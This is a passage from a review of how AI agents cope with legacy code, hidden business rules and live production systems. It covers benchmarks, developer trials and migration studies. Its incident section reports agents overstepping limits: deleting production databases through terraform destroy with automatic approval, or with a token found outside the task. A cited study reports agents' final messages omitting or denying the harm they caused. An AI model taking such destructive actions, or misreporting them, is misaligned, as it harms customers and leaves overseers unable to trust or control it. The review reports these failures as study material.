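The two Claude models did equally well when somebody had stated the rules, but Fable 5.1 found two to three times as many hidden facts as Sonnet 5. A company that chose between them on an ordinary test would not have seen this difference. The smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance, since even the best score, 18 of 24, has a 95% confidence interval from 55% to 88%.

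Running code helped only with the stated rules, raising GPT-6 Astra's score on them from 8 to 24. A script can search 3,000 tickets in seconds, but the agent still has to identify which records the company relies on.

The strongest agents were good at finding some kinds of hidden fact. On the four questions where someone states the rule on a call, Fable 5.1 got all 12 attempts right in the program without code. Another question required agents to use the rows of an old report to work out how the company had calculated a total, then repeat the calculation on current data. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did this correctly every time, in both programs. This supports the view that agents can investigate a site for themselves, at least where they can check their guesses against an old result.

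### Stopping at the first plausible record

Two questions defeated almost every agent. In one, a customer had received three renewal offers, and the agent had to say which one the customer signed. Each offer gave the last day on which its price was valid, and only one was still valid on the day of signing. The other question asked which engineer had the most unfinished tasks on the company's roadmap, its plan of future work. The company had two roadmap projects on file, one of them abandoned. The agents gave one correct answer in 72 attempts. (The paper's abstract says 84, but 12 agents with three attempts at each of two questions make 72.)

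The records also conflicted in a third question, where two sales systems gave different amounts for the same deal. A label on one record named the other system as authoritative. Fable 5.1 answered correctly in all six attempts, so a single written label may be enough for a strong agent to resolve such a conflict.

Gruenbaum and colleagues infer that on the two hardest questions an agent reads the record the question names, finds a plausible value and stops. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra never declined to answer these questions and made only 7 to 17 tool calls on average for each, compared with 17 to 109 for each of the other six. In its 36 attempts at the other six, GPT-6 Astra was right 25 times, declined to answer 10 times and failed in some other way once. In its 12 attempts at the two hardest, it always answered and was always wrong. So it usually declined when it could not find an answer,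 but not when it had found a wrong one.

The explanation is plausible but unproven. The researchers did not keep the agents' answers or a record of what they read, so we can't rule out that an agent looked at all three offers and chose badly. But Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra got that question wrong in all 12 of their combined attempts. Random picks would do that badly less than 1% of the time, so something probably drew the agents to the wrong offer, perhaps the fact that it was the newest.

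The answer key could also be wrong. A customer can sign an expired offer if the supplier agrees, so an experienced salesperson might dispute the answer. Gruenbaum and colleagues did not test people on the questions, so we can't tell whether a careful employee would have done better.

Other features of the test may make it easier than real work. Four of the eight questions contain the word "actually", which hints that the obvious record is wrong. The newcomer at the invented wholesaler got no such hint about status 40. The planted remarks also come at the very end of calls that are otherwise about something else, so they might stand out to a person reading the transcript.

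All the results come from eight questions about one generated company. In an earlier paper, *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), the same team accepts that researchers who generate a company must demonstrate that its data are realistic. Eon, where the researchers work, offers Era as a product for testing agents, so it has an interest in the test seeming realistic and hard. The contrast between the two sets of questions is large enough to take seriously, but the exact scores are weak evidence about any real office.

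### Unwritten rules in program code

Jiang and colleagues studied the same difficulty in 25 real software projects. Their percentages are consistent with a set of 131 tasks, which would mean that an agent using DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25 unaided and 30 when given the source code it needed. The researchers then had the agent explore each project and summarise what it learned about that code. Adding the summaries improved the result by only 4.8%, or about one task.

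The document search function that failed every test broke another unwritten rule besides the one about the shared register. The program puts each user's query into a fixed template before converting it to numbers. It has to do the same with the stored documents, or the two sets of numbers will not match well. The agent left out the template for the documents. It had no reason to look for this rule, because the task description and the required interface both seemed complete.

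Supplying the missing knowledge helped some models a lot. When the system showed DeepSeek-V3.2 notes from its practice sessions, the model solved 42 tasks instead of 25. GPT-5.5 improved from 21 to 56, but Qwen3.6-Plus only from 34 to 36. Even with the notes, all three models failed more than half of the tasks, and missing knowledge may not explain every failure.

Another experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that reading code can often reveal such rules, although they conclude that it cannot. They had the agent write its notes from reading alone, without practice, and still showed it each note when it touched the relevant code. It solved 36 tasks, so notes from reading produced 11 of the 17 extra solutions. Apparently the agent could find many of the rules by reading but needed a reminder when one applied. This is encouraging for companies with old code, because an agent can read a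 program even if it no longer runs.

### When the agent may ask

Neither experiment let the agent ask anyone questions, as a new employee would. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested whether agents ask questions at the right time. They removed or muddled three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. In one task, for example, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a missing piece of information only if asked about it.

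Four models from early 2026 solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts when they had all the information. When they had to decide whether to ask for it, they solved 4% to 24%. The low scores came partly from the number of gaps in each task. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked questions about 61% of the gaps. If it had an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four gaps, it would ask about all four 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts 36% of the time. It solved 39% of those tasks.

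Models have since become much better at this test. Scale Labs' current results table, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, lists about 80% for the best model and 77% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise may come from changes to how Scale runs the test, because the score for the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, has gone from 24% to 38%. But Trinh and colleagues also showed that training can improve how a model asks questions. When they rewarded a fairly small model for useful questions and penalised it slightly for useless ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with programming.

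The gaps in HiL-Bench are easier to notice than a hidden fact. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (Li and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes a known question whose answer is missing from a question nobody has thought to ask. "Quick" without a definition raises the first kind of question. The 0 in Dovewood's contract and the manual's definition of status 40 both look like answers, so an agent could score perfectly on HiL-Bench and still bill the 312 customers.

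Agents can also be told to ask questions before they start. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents questioned a simulated client and then built new software based on one of 100 real freelance jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on questions about what the client wanted, and its software passed every test in 67 of the jobs. However, each job had only one client to ask, and that client knew all the requirements.

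At a legacy site, finding the right person may be the harder part. Hsu and Lu (2026), in *Where Knowledge and Authority Sit Changes What an Agent Benchmark Can Resolve*, tested four models on the same 18 customer service tasks. Average success was 83% when the agent had all the tools itself and 74% when it worked through one colleague who had them. It fell to 45% when six simulated colleagues shared the knowledge and tools and the agent had to discover who had what. Between the one-colleague and six-colleague versions, success fell by 63 percentage points for the oldest model, GPT-5.2, but by only 11 for the newest, GPT-5.6 Sol.

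Hsu and Lu's simulated colleagues were less helpful than most real ones because they never referred the agent to anyone else. In 72 of the 118 failures with six colleagues, the agent had approached the right colleague but still lacked something it needed. The data do not show whether the agent asked badly or the colleague answered badly.

Agents may not ask questions unless told to, even before a large or irreversible change. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five common set-ups of coding agents on 69 kinds of system maintenance task. The researchers varied how clearly the instruction identified its target and how much damage a mistake could do, but kept the correct action the same. Unclear targets accounted for most of the actions on the wrong target, and signs of greater danger had only a weak effect on what the agents did. An operator who wants an agent to check before a risky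 change should therefore require it to, and preferably block the change until somebody approves it.

### People in the same job

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the human comparison that Era lacks. Its agents work a simulated day in an office job, with language models playing their colleagues. The 100 tasks are technically easy, but the agent has to know whose approval it needs and what it may tell whom. In every case, the site contained something from which the agent could have learned what was expected.

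In one task, the agent schedules programmes for a television station and has to move a show that an advertiser had paid to appear in. Under a contract in its files, the agent may not offer the advertiser another slot until the sales manager agrees. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best agent in the study, followed this rule in one of three attempts and broke it in the other two. It succeeded at least once in three attempts on 84% of all tasks, but all three times on only 50%. So agents can also miss a rule that somebody wrote down, and a single successful trial is weak evidence that an agent knows the rule.

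A second AI model is not a reliable safeguard either. Barres and colleagues asked five models whether an agent had handled its day well, without showing them the list of requirements. Four of the five approved more than half of the failed days. Fable 5.2 identified the offer to the advertiser but classed it as within the agent's authority.

Professionals who did the same jobs alone met 39.6% of the requirements, and with an AI assistant they met about 60%. The average agent did better than the people, with or without assistants, on nearly everything. It led by 26 percentage points on technical requirements but by only one point on keeping confidences and treating colleagues fairly, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. The comparison favours the agents, because the clock ran at eight times normal speed for the people, while reading took the agents no simulated time.

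The study compares agents with people who were also new to the company and would not know what status 40 means either. A company deciding whether an agent can replace an employee of ten years needs to compare the agent with that employee, and none of these tests does so.

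## Trials of AI agents on old code

The professionals in CoworkerBench were as new to their jobs as the agents. METR, the organisation that measures agents' time horizons, has run trials with programmers who know their code thoroughly. For the first, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), METR recruited 16 open-source developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They are better maintained than most legacy sites, but old enough to have developed quirks.

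### Experienced developers on their own code

The developers supplied 246 real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use AI. Because they chose the tasks before the toss, they could not make AI look faster by saving the easier ones for it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

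Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The raw difference was 34%, but the researchers adjusted it because the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions.

The developers did not notice that AI was slowing them down. They had expected it to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20%. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, a developer who thinks AI saved 20% must believe the task would have taken about 149 minutes without it. Yahoo's engineers could have made a similar error when they estimated that their agents' "skills" saved them 2.6 hours a week.

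The developers spent some of their time correcting the AI. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to its code. AI also slowed them more on tasks they already knew how to do. Becker and colleagues treat these explanations as suggestive, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

Developers also said that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. One, working on an ordinary open-source project, explained that a particular line of code had to stay because of "this weird case of backwards compatibility", which the model had no information about. The developer could protect the line, but an agent working alone might well have deleted it.

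Projects also have standards that their automatic tests don't check. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have refused roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks from real projects. At that rate, an agent that passes the tests on 60% of tasks would produce an acceptable change on only about 30%. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike a human contributor, had no chance to respond to the maintainers' objections. One round of comments might have made many of the rejected changes acceptable, but someone who knows the project's standards would have to write those comments.

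### The second trial

In August 2025, METR began another trial with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, tasks took 4% less time with AI (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

Both figures are probably too low, because developers withheld the tasks best suited to AI from the trial. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. Others declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50.

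For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that each take an hour by hand. AI makes no difference to 50 of them and halves the time for the other 50, so it saves 25% overall. If the developer holds back 30 of the tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers 70 tasks and measures a saving of 10 hours in 70, or 14%.

The first trial had some of the same bias. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes how one participant held back tasks that felt too important or daunting to attempt without AI, as well as large open-ended ones. The true slowdown in early 2025 may therefore have been smaller than 19%.

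The first trial's slowdown is an outdated estimate of how AI affects experienced developers. METR thinks AI probably speeds them up now, but calls its data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup, and much stronger models have come out since. The developers in the first trial misjudged their own speed, which is still a good reason to measure time savings instead of asking people about them.

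The new results are also weak evidence against the idea that old, complicated projects explain the original slowdown. If that were true, AI should have helped the new recruits more, since their projects included smaller and less mature ones, but it seems to have helped them less. The evidence is weak because the two groups' intervals overlap almost entirely and the groups may have held back different tasks.

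### Public code and private code

Most tests of coding agents use public projects, while most legacy code is private. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on both kinds, with 731 tasks from 11 public projects and 276 from 18 private startup codebases. GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the private ones. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 42.7% and 9.1%.

These scores are from September 2025. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The old private scores therefore don't show how often today's agents fail, though the gap between public and private scores may persist.

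One possible cause is that models remember public code from their training. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences discourage commercial use of the code for training, but developers may have trained on it anyway. In *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (2025), the best agent solved 23% of tasks from projects that an older benchmark had made familiar and 19% of tasks from other projects, although the other projects were smaller and simpler. Later evidence points against this explanation. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) found that three Claude models could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word. The models were not measurably better at working on the projects they had memorised, though the estimates were too rough to rule out a moderate advantage.

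Faulty tasks could also distort the comparison. OpenAI audited the public tasks and judged about 30% of them broken, mostly because the tests required details missing from the instructions or were too weak to catch an incomplete solution. Its automated review found 200 broken tasks, and its human reviewers found 249. The best model's score of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks. That is more than the number of sound tasks, so it must have passed at least 28% of the broken ones by the automated count, or 42% by the human count. It may have benefited from weak tests, guessed the missing details or reproduced solutions memorized in training. OpenAI no longer recommends the benchmark. If a larger share of the private tasks is broken, that would explain some of the gap.

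The private tasks may also be harder. Nobody matched them with the public ones for difficulty, and results vary a good deal between repositories.

The gap is weaker evidence about legacy sites than it first appears. The private code came from early-stage startups, so it was probably young. The researchers also gave the agents written requirements for each task to remove the kind of ambiguity that causes trouble at an old site. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) calls the transfer of results from a public benchmark to a large company's code "an assumption to test". A company can test it by giving an agent the code as it stood before changes its own programmers made last month, then comparing the agent's changes with theirs.

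### Twenty requests in a row

Benchmarks usually give an agent one task in code that people wrote, then start afresh. An agent left in charge of a codebase would have to keep building on its own work. Cuadron and Gupta tested this situation with 280 chains of 20 requests, which they took from the histories of 140 Python projects. The agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code left by the previous requests. Hidden tests checked the code after every request, but the agent didn't see the results.

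The ten agents completed 95% of individual requests, but on average only 51% of the chains ended with all the hidden tests passing. Much of this drop comes from multiplying the probabilities of success at each step. An agent with an independent 95% chance of getting each request right would get 20 in a row right 36% of the time. In the experiment, 39% of the chains had no missed request or newly broken test at any step. The 51% figure is higher because it also counts chains in which the agent repaired its earlier mistakes by the end.

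The agents' mistakes also made later requests more likely to fail. Within the chains, the agents completed only 66% to 84% of the requests, partly because an earlier error could make a later request's tests fail. The table excludes these failures and shows how often the next request failed for other reasons.

| Earlier requests still failing | Next request fails, average of ten models | Next request fails, Claude Opus 5.5 |
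|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| One | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Two | 17.6% | 8.1% |
| Three or more | 26.4% | 21.9% |

Difficult projects produce more old mistakes and more new ones, so the table exaggerates the effect of old mistakes on new ones. To correct for this, the researchers took requests that followed a mistake and had agents attempt them on the original developers' code instead. The failure rate was 9 to 19 percentage points lower, so the broken code caused many of the failures.

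In an invented example, a user's third request is for a program that stores prices without tax, but the agent misreads it and stores them with tax. The agent writes its own tests from the same misunderstanding, so they pass. In a new conversation, the user's fourth request is for a monthly sales report, and the agent adds up the stored prices because nothing about them looks wrong. The user then asks for tax on the report in the fifth request, and the agent adds it a second time. Correcting the stored prices now requires checking everything that uses them.

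The agent has left code in which "price" means "price with tax", and no document records this. Such oddities build up over decades at a legacy site, but in these chains they appeared within the first five requests.

The trouble came mainly from mistakes that nobody had caught, rather than from poor code. When the researchers made sure that all the earlier requests had passed, agents did almost as well on their own code as on the developers', with an average difference of one percentage point. Each of the ten models reviewed 2,180 pieces of finished work, half of them wrong, and their verdicts were right 53% of the time. Some models accepted nearly everything, while others rejected about half of the correct work.

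After each request that failed an outside check, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and let it try one repair. This raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. Once an agent had repaired a mistake, the next request was no more likely to fail than if the mistake had never happened. But the repairs sometimes broke other things, and the share of chains with a newly broken test rose by 3 to 9 points. One round of naming the failing tests worked about as well as three rounds of saying only that something was wrong.

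Someone who uses a program every day can do this kind of check without reading any code. Occasional false alarms do little harm, since rejecting one correct piece of work in ten lowered completion by at most two points. But the check catches only visible errors. Someone would probably complain about double tax on a report within a month, while a wrong figure that nobody looks at could remain for years.

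The chains leave out some help a real agent would have, such as notes from earlier sessions. Cuadron and Gupta also didn't test people under the same conditions, and a programmer who had to make 20 changes with no feedback would make mistakes too. Many of the projects were small, and language models wrote the requests based on the original developers' tests.

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) found a slower kind of damage in programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended as the requirements changed. In 77% of the runs, a growing share of the program's complexity ended up in a few overgrown functions. The best of 15 agents passed every test at only 14.8% of the stages, and none solved a whole problem. Instructions to write cleaner code improved the initial code but didn't slow the decline. The newest model tested was GPT-5.5, and stronger ones may do better. The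 results suggest that code which passes its tests and can support the next request may still become hard to change after many more.

### Moving old systems to new languages

A company that moves an old program to a modern language usually wants it to behave exactly as before. This should suit an agent, which can read the old code as a complete description of what the new code has to do. But the agent also has to reproduce every exception that somebody added over the years.

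Alves and colleagues had Claude Code, using the model Opus 4.6, move 12 features of a program for running shopping malls from Visual Basic 6 to C#. The agent had the old source code and three files of instructions for each feature. It worked without human feedback and averaged just under five minutes per feature. One of the researchers, who maintains the old system, had listed 331 business rules and database operations in the original code and checked how many survived the move.

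The agent kept 70% of the 331 items overall, but 92% for simple features and only 47% for complex ones. The two complex features contained 130 of the items and, by these percentages, account for about 70 of the roughly 100 that the agent lost. One of them handles purchase requests, with several levels of approval. A mall could probably use the new screen for colours straight away, but would be unwise to approve any spending through the new purchasing screen.

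A complex feature cost about $10 in model fees, so a company could easily afford several attempts and a long round of corrections. The expensive part is knowing what is missing, which here took an engineer who already maintained the system. The agent had only one session and the study includes only two complex features, so 47% is a rough estimate of what an agent achieves before anyone reviews its work.

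Results look far better when the old programs come with tests. *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (Lwin and Kumar, 2026) used a public suite of COBOL programs with known correct outputs. It compared a fixed workflow, in which software always applied, validated and tested the new code in the same order, with one in which the model chose each step. Both workflows used the same models, prompts and tools.

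| Model | Matching outputs, fixed workflow | Matching outputs, model's choice | Fully successful runs, fixed workflow | Fully successful runs, model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.6% | 96.4% | 90.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.0% | 93.7% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 87.2% | 90.6% |

The fixed workflow was slightly more accurate on average and in its worst runs, and it cut the text the models had to process by a factor of up to 3.5. Letting the model choose produced more programs that passed every test. Lwin and Kumar favour the fixed workflow for its stability and cost. A bank might reasonably prefer to let the model choose, since a payroll program that fails one test in 30 is still unusable. The differences between the two approaches are small compared with the gap between these scores and the 47% for complex features at the mall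 company.

The COBOL programs were easier in several ways. They test whether a compiler follows the language standard, so their correct behaviour is public and not specific to any one company. They average about 1,200 lines. *Spec2COBOLRot* (Espinasse, Khelladi and Acher, 2026) examined 14 payroll programs from a real legacy application. These average almost 9,000 lines, and the longest has more than 28,000. They also contain an average of 287 "go to" commands each, which jump to another part of the program and make it hard to follow.

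Models also train on little real COBOL, because companies keep it private. Dau, Tan and colleagues (2026) searched public repositories for *COBOL-Coder* and ended up with 31,492 programs that compiled, or about 38 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). General code models train on trillions. Reading COBOL seems much easier for models than writing it. The researchers' specialised model solved 84% of short exercises when translating from COBOL to Java, but 35% when translating from Java to COBOL. This is good news for migration, which mostly requires reading COBOL.

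#### Rules that disappear in translation

A telephone company's program refused orders from suspended accounts, except orders to disconnect the service. *AgentModernize* (Ahmed and Galib, 2026) describes a translation of this program that compiled and ran but silently dropped the exception, which had been in use for 15 years. The exception presumably let the company disconnect customers who had stopped paying. Tests with ordinary customers would not have revealed the error.

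Ahmed and Galib then built a system that lists the business rules in an old program before writing new code. On eight invented scenarios, its lists included 92% of the rules that an expert had identified. But the code it wrote from these lists passed only 23% of the behaviour tests, compared with 12% when the model translated the program in one go.

These scores come mainly from GPT-4o-mini, a small and now very old model, so they are a poor guide to current success rates. Stronger models did better without the extra steps. Jiang and colleagues saw a related weakness in a newer model, which could often find a project's unwritten rules by reading but needed a reminder when one applied. A written list of rules is useful even if the agent doesn't need it, because people who know the business can read it and say what is missing.

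### Two large rewrites

Other rewrites have gone much better. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described using Claude to move Bun, a program he created to run JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust.

GitHub has done a comparable rewrite of the software that runs its Copilot coding agent, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, November 2026). Both rewrites are evidence against the view that agents can't handle large existing programs.

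Bun had several advantages that an old business system usually lacks. It has a large test suite, mostly in JavaScript and TypeScript, so the same tests can check both the Zig and the Rust version. Much of its correct behaviour is public because it follows the JavaScript standard and imitates Node.js, an older program for the same purpose. Its creator was available to answer questions that the tests and standards left open. Bun was also only a few years old, so few of the reasons behind its code are likely to have been lost.

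GitHub also had a working version, which its staff knew, to compare with the new one. The mall company had the old program and an engineer who maintained it, but in the experiment the agent could not consult the engineer, who checked the result only at the end. The same model might have done much better on the complex features with a few weeks of tests and corrections.

The success rate of such rewrites is hard to estimate because companies seldom write about the ones they abandon. Anthropic, which makes Claude, bought Bun in 2025, and GitHub sells the agent whose software was rebuilt, so both companies have an interest in reporting success. Faults may also take months to appear. Still, the two cases suggest that a codebase's size alone need not be an obstacle when an agent can check its work and an expert can answer its questions.

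### Recording what the old system does

A company whose old program has no tests can make some by recording what the program does. The consultant Michael Feathers called these "characterization tests" in his book *Working Effectively with Legacy Code* (2004). Unlike ordinary tests, they check only that the program still does what it did before, so nobody has to know what it should do.

Agents can do most of the work of comparing a new program's output with the old one's. For an invoicing program, this means saving a copy of the database, running the old program on it and keeping every invoice as a reference. The new program then runs on the same copy, and a script lists the invoices that differ. Both runs must use the same date and any random numbers must match, and neither run must send real emails or payments.

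Such tests address the main weakness that Cuadron and Gupta found. When an agent writes tests from its own understanding of a request, it repeats its misunderstandings in the tests. Recorded results come from the old program, so they can expose those misunderstandings. They can also show exactly which case failed, which helped agents more than learning only that something had failed.

The value of trials that replay recorded orders depends on which cases the recording includes. Suppose one order in 10,000 is a request to disconnect a suspended account. A random sample of 1,000 orders has about a 90% chance of missing it, and a sample of 50,000 has less than a 1% chance. Testing rules that apply only at the end of the year requires a recording that covers that period. An agent can also read the old code to find conditions that the sample never triggers, write inputs for them, and run the old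 program to get the expected outputs.

Recorded tests preserve the old program's mistakes, and checking Canada's new payroll system against Phoenix has the same problem. The tests also don't show whether a difference is a fault or an improvement. If the newcomer at the invented wholesaler had run the nightly invoicing job on a copy of the data before and after changing status 40, the comparison would have listed 312 new invoices. The newcomer believed those orders were overdue for billing and might have taken the list as proof that the change worked. Someone from the warehouse would have seen at once that the goods were still at the border.

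## Incident reports and surveys of AI agents in live use

In a trial, an agent works on a copy of the code, so its mistakes harm nobody. Companies also let agents work directly on systems that customers use, and some have published accounts of what went wrong. Two of the most detailed accounts describe incidents in February and April 2026. In each, with no attacker involved, an agent deleted the live production database that a small company's customers depended on.

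### The DataTalks.Club deletion

DataTalks.Club runs online data courses. Its platform ran on Amazon's cloud service, AWS, and held two and a half years of students' homework, projects and scores. Alexey Grigorev, the founder, managed the platform with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written plan. Terraform lists what it has created in a "state file" and uses that file to determine what exists.

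According to Grigorev's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata), the trouble began when he used the agent Claude Code to move an unrelated website to AWS. To save $5 to $10 a month, he put the website in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, although the agent advised keeping them apart. He had also just changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without that file, Terraform had no record of the platform and began to create it all again. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the process, but it had already created some duplicates.

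He then told the agent to delete only the duplicates. While it worked, he copied the old Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of equipment. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one without Grigorev noticing. When the agent had trouble deleting the duplicates one at a time, it switched to "terraform destroy", a command that deletes everything listed in the state file. The agent wrote that because Terraform had created the duplicates, removing them through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue.

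The agent acted as though the state file listed only the duplicates. That had been true earlier in the evening, but the agent had since replaced that file with the old one, which had been missing. The old file listed the whole course platform, so the command deleted all of it. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but the platform was deleted because the agent used the old file. With the file it replaced, the same command should have removed only the duplicates.

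Terraform normally shows a list of what it is about to delete and waits for someone to type "yes". The agent ran the command with automatic approval, so nobody read the list. The damage could spread because the website and the platform shared one setup and the agent had permission to delete both. The automatic backups disappeared along with the database. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

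In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility for the failure and says he teaches Terraform, so inexperience was not the cause. He was watching the agent, but he too was wrong about what the command would delete.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes booking and payment software for car rental companies, in nine seconds. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, described the deletion the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane). The hosting company, Railway, gave its own account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (Abdelwahab).

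The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some login details did not match. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that Railway hosts. To do this it needed a token, a kind of password for programs, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token for adding and removing web addresses. The agent used it to send Railway a single deletion command, which Railway's system carried out without asking for confirmation.

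When Crane asked why, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". This explanation fits the events, but an agent's account of its own mistake is weak evidence. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt reported incidents offline and ran agents on them. In 77 of the 136 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm.

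The volume in fact held the production database, and the token gave access to everything in the account. Customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website, but a deletion command from a program took effect immediately. The backups that PocketOS relied on disappeared with the volume.

This difference between the website and the programming interface had already affected another customer. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for the return of a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee answered that the 48-hour period in the documentation on volumes applied only to the website. The documentation on the programming interface described deletions made through it as permanent. Anyone who read only the page on volumes would have found a rule that seemed to apply but did not, much like the look-alike records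 that misled agents in the tests with planted facts.

Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one task or environment. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, but conceded that the easiest option gave a token more access than the work required.

Customers were arriving for cars that Saturday and the rental companies had no record of them, so Crane spent the day helping the companies reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. His most recent usable backup at that point was three months old, but Railway kept disaster backups at another location. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Crane later said Railway's chief executive had the data restored within 30 minutes of finding out.

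In both incidents the agent used a valid command that did more than its context suggested, as Knight Capital's technicians did when they restored their old code. The agent could have checked first, since Terraform would have listed the equipment and Railway's documentation described the deletion as permanent. Either check would have taken a minute, but the agent already had an answer that seemed good enough.

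### Catalogues of incidents

Two incidents are too few to show which causes are common. Wang, Alam and colleagues collected 253 reports from January 2025 to October 2026 and had AI agents check each one against the most detailed source available. The checks led to corrections in 76 reports. The sources contradicted another two. In one of these, a headline blamed an agent for deleting a season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation had found human error.

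They then sorted 199 incidents by root cause. In 82, the agent followed untrusted instructions, for example from a web page, and in 21 it used a malicious or altered tool. Most of those were attacks, largely demonstrations by researchers that harmed no one. The table gives the main causes that don't require an attacker.

| Root cause | What the agent did | All 199 incidents | The 72 with real-world harm |
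|---|---|---|---|
| Unchecked authority | Took a high-impact action that a human process would confirm or limit | 27 | 21 |
| Goal overreach | Went beyond its task | 27 | 10 |
| Wrong target | Acted on the wrong environment, file, recipient or amount | 25 | 23 |
| Instruction disregard | Broke an explicit rule from its user | 8 | 7 |

Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, 62 had no attacker. The most common harm was data loss, in 32 cases. The DataTalks.Club deletion is classed as a wrong target, but the categories overlap, and the PocketOS deletion could go in any of the first three rows. When another model relabelled the 72 incidents, it assigned the same root cause to 55.

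*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. Of the 92 failures without an attacker, 87 did real harm, compared with only five of the 285 weaknesses or demonstrations that researchers reported. The share of harmful events in such a list therefore depends mainly on which kinds of events its compilers collect.

The registry's raw harm rates can also mislead about the danger of autonomy. Among 336 events in which a generative AI system acted, 8% of those involving simple assistants caused real harm, compared with 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But most of the records on assistants describe researchers' demonstrations, while most of those on autonomous agents describe events in real use. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry for how each event came to light, the shares were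 42% for assistants and 45% for autonomous agents. Some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two events, so it doesn't prove that autonomy is harmless.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, compared 695 incidents by how much the agent did between points of human involvement. They classed 453 as low autonomy and 242 as high, and found the same 12 kinds of failure in both groups. The groups differed in how much people could still do about a failure. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what it was asked to do. A low-autonomy example is an image program that lightened an Asian student's skin when she asked for a more professional portrait. She could see the result and throw it away. A high-autonomy example is an agent that bought a dozen eggs for about $31 on a journalist's card when he had asked it to find cheap ones.

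Agents also fail because the software around them breaks. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) closely examined 385 of 13,602 fault reports and repairs from 40 public projects that build agents or tools for them. The most common root cause, at 28.0%, was a mismatch in data formats, where one part of a program produced data in a form that another part did not accept. In one project, the program crashed because a function returned nothing instead of the expected pair of values. Updates to outside software that the program relies on accounted for 21.9%. Faults in the supporting infrastructure outnumbered those in the agent's reasoning and control by 155 to 86.

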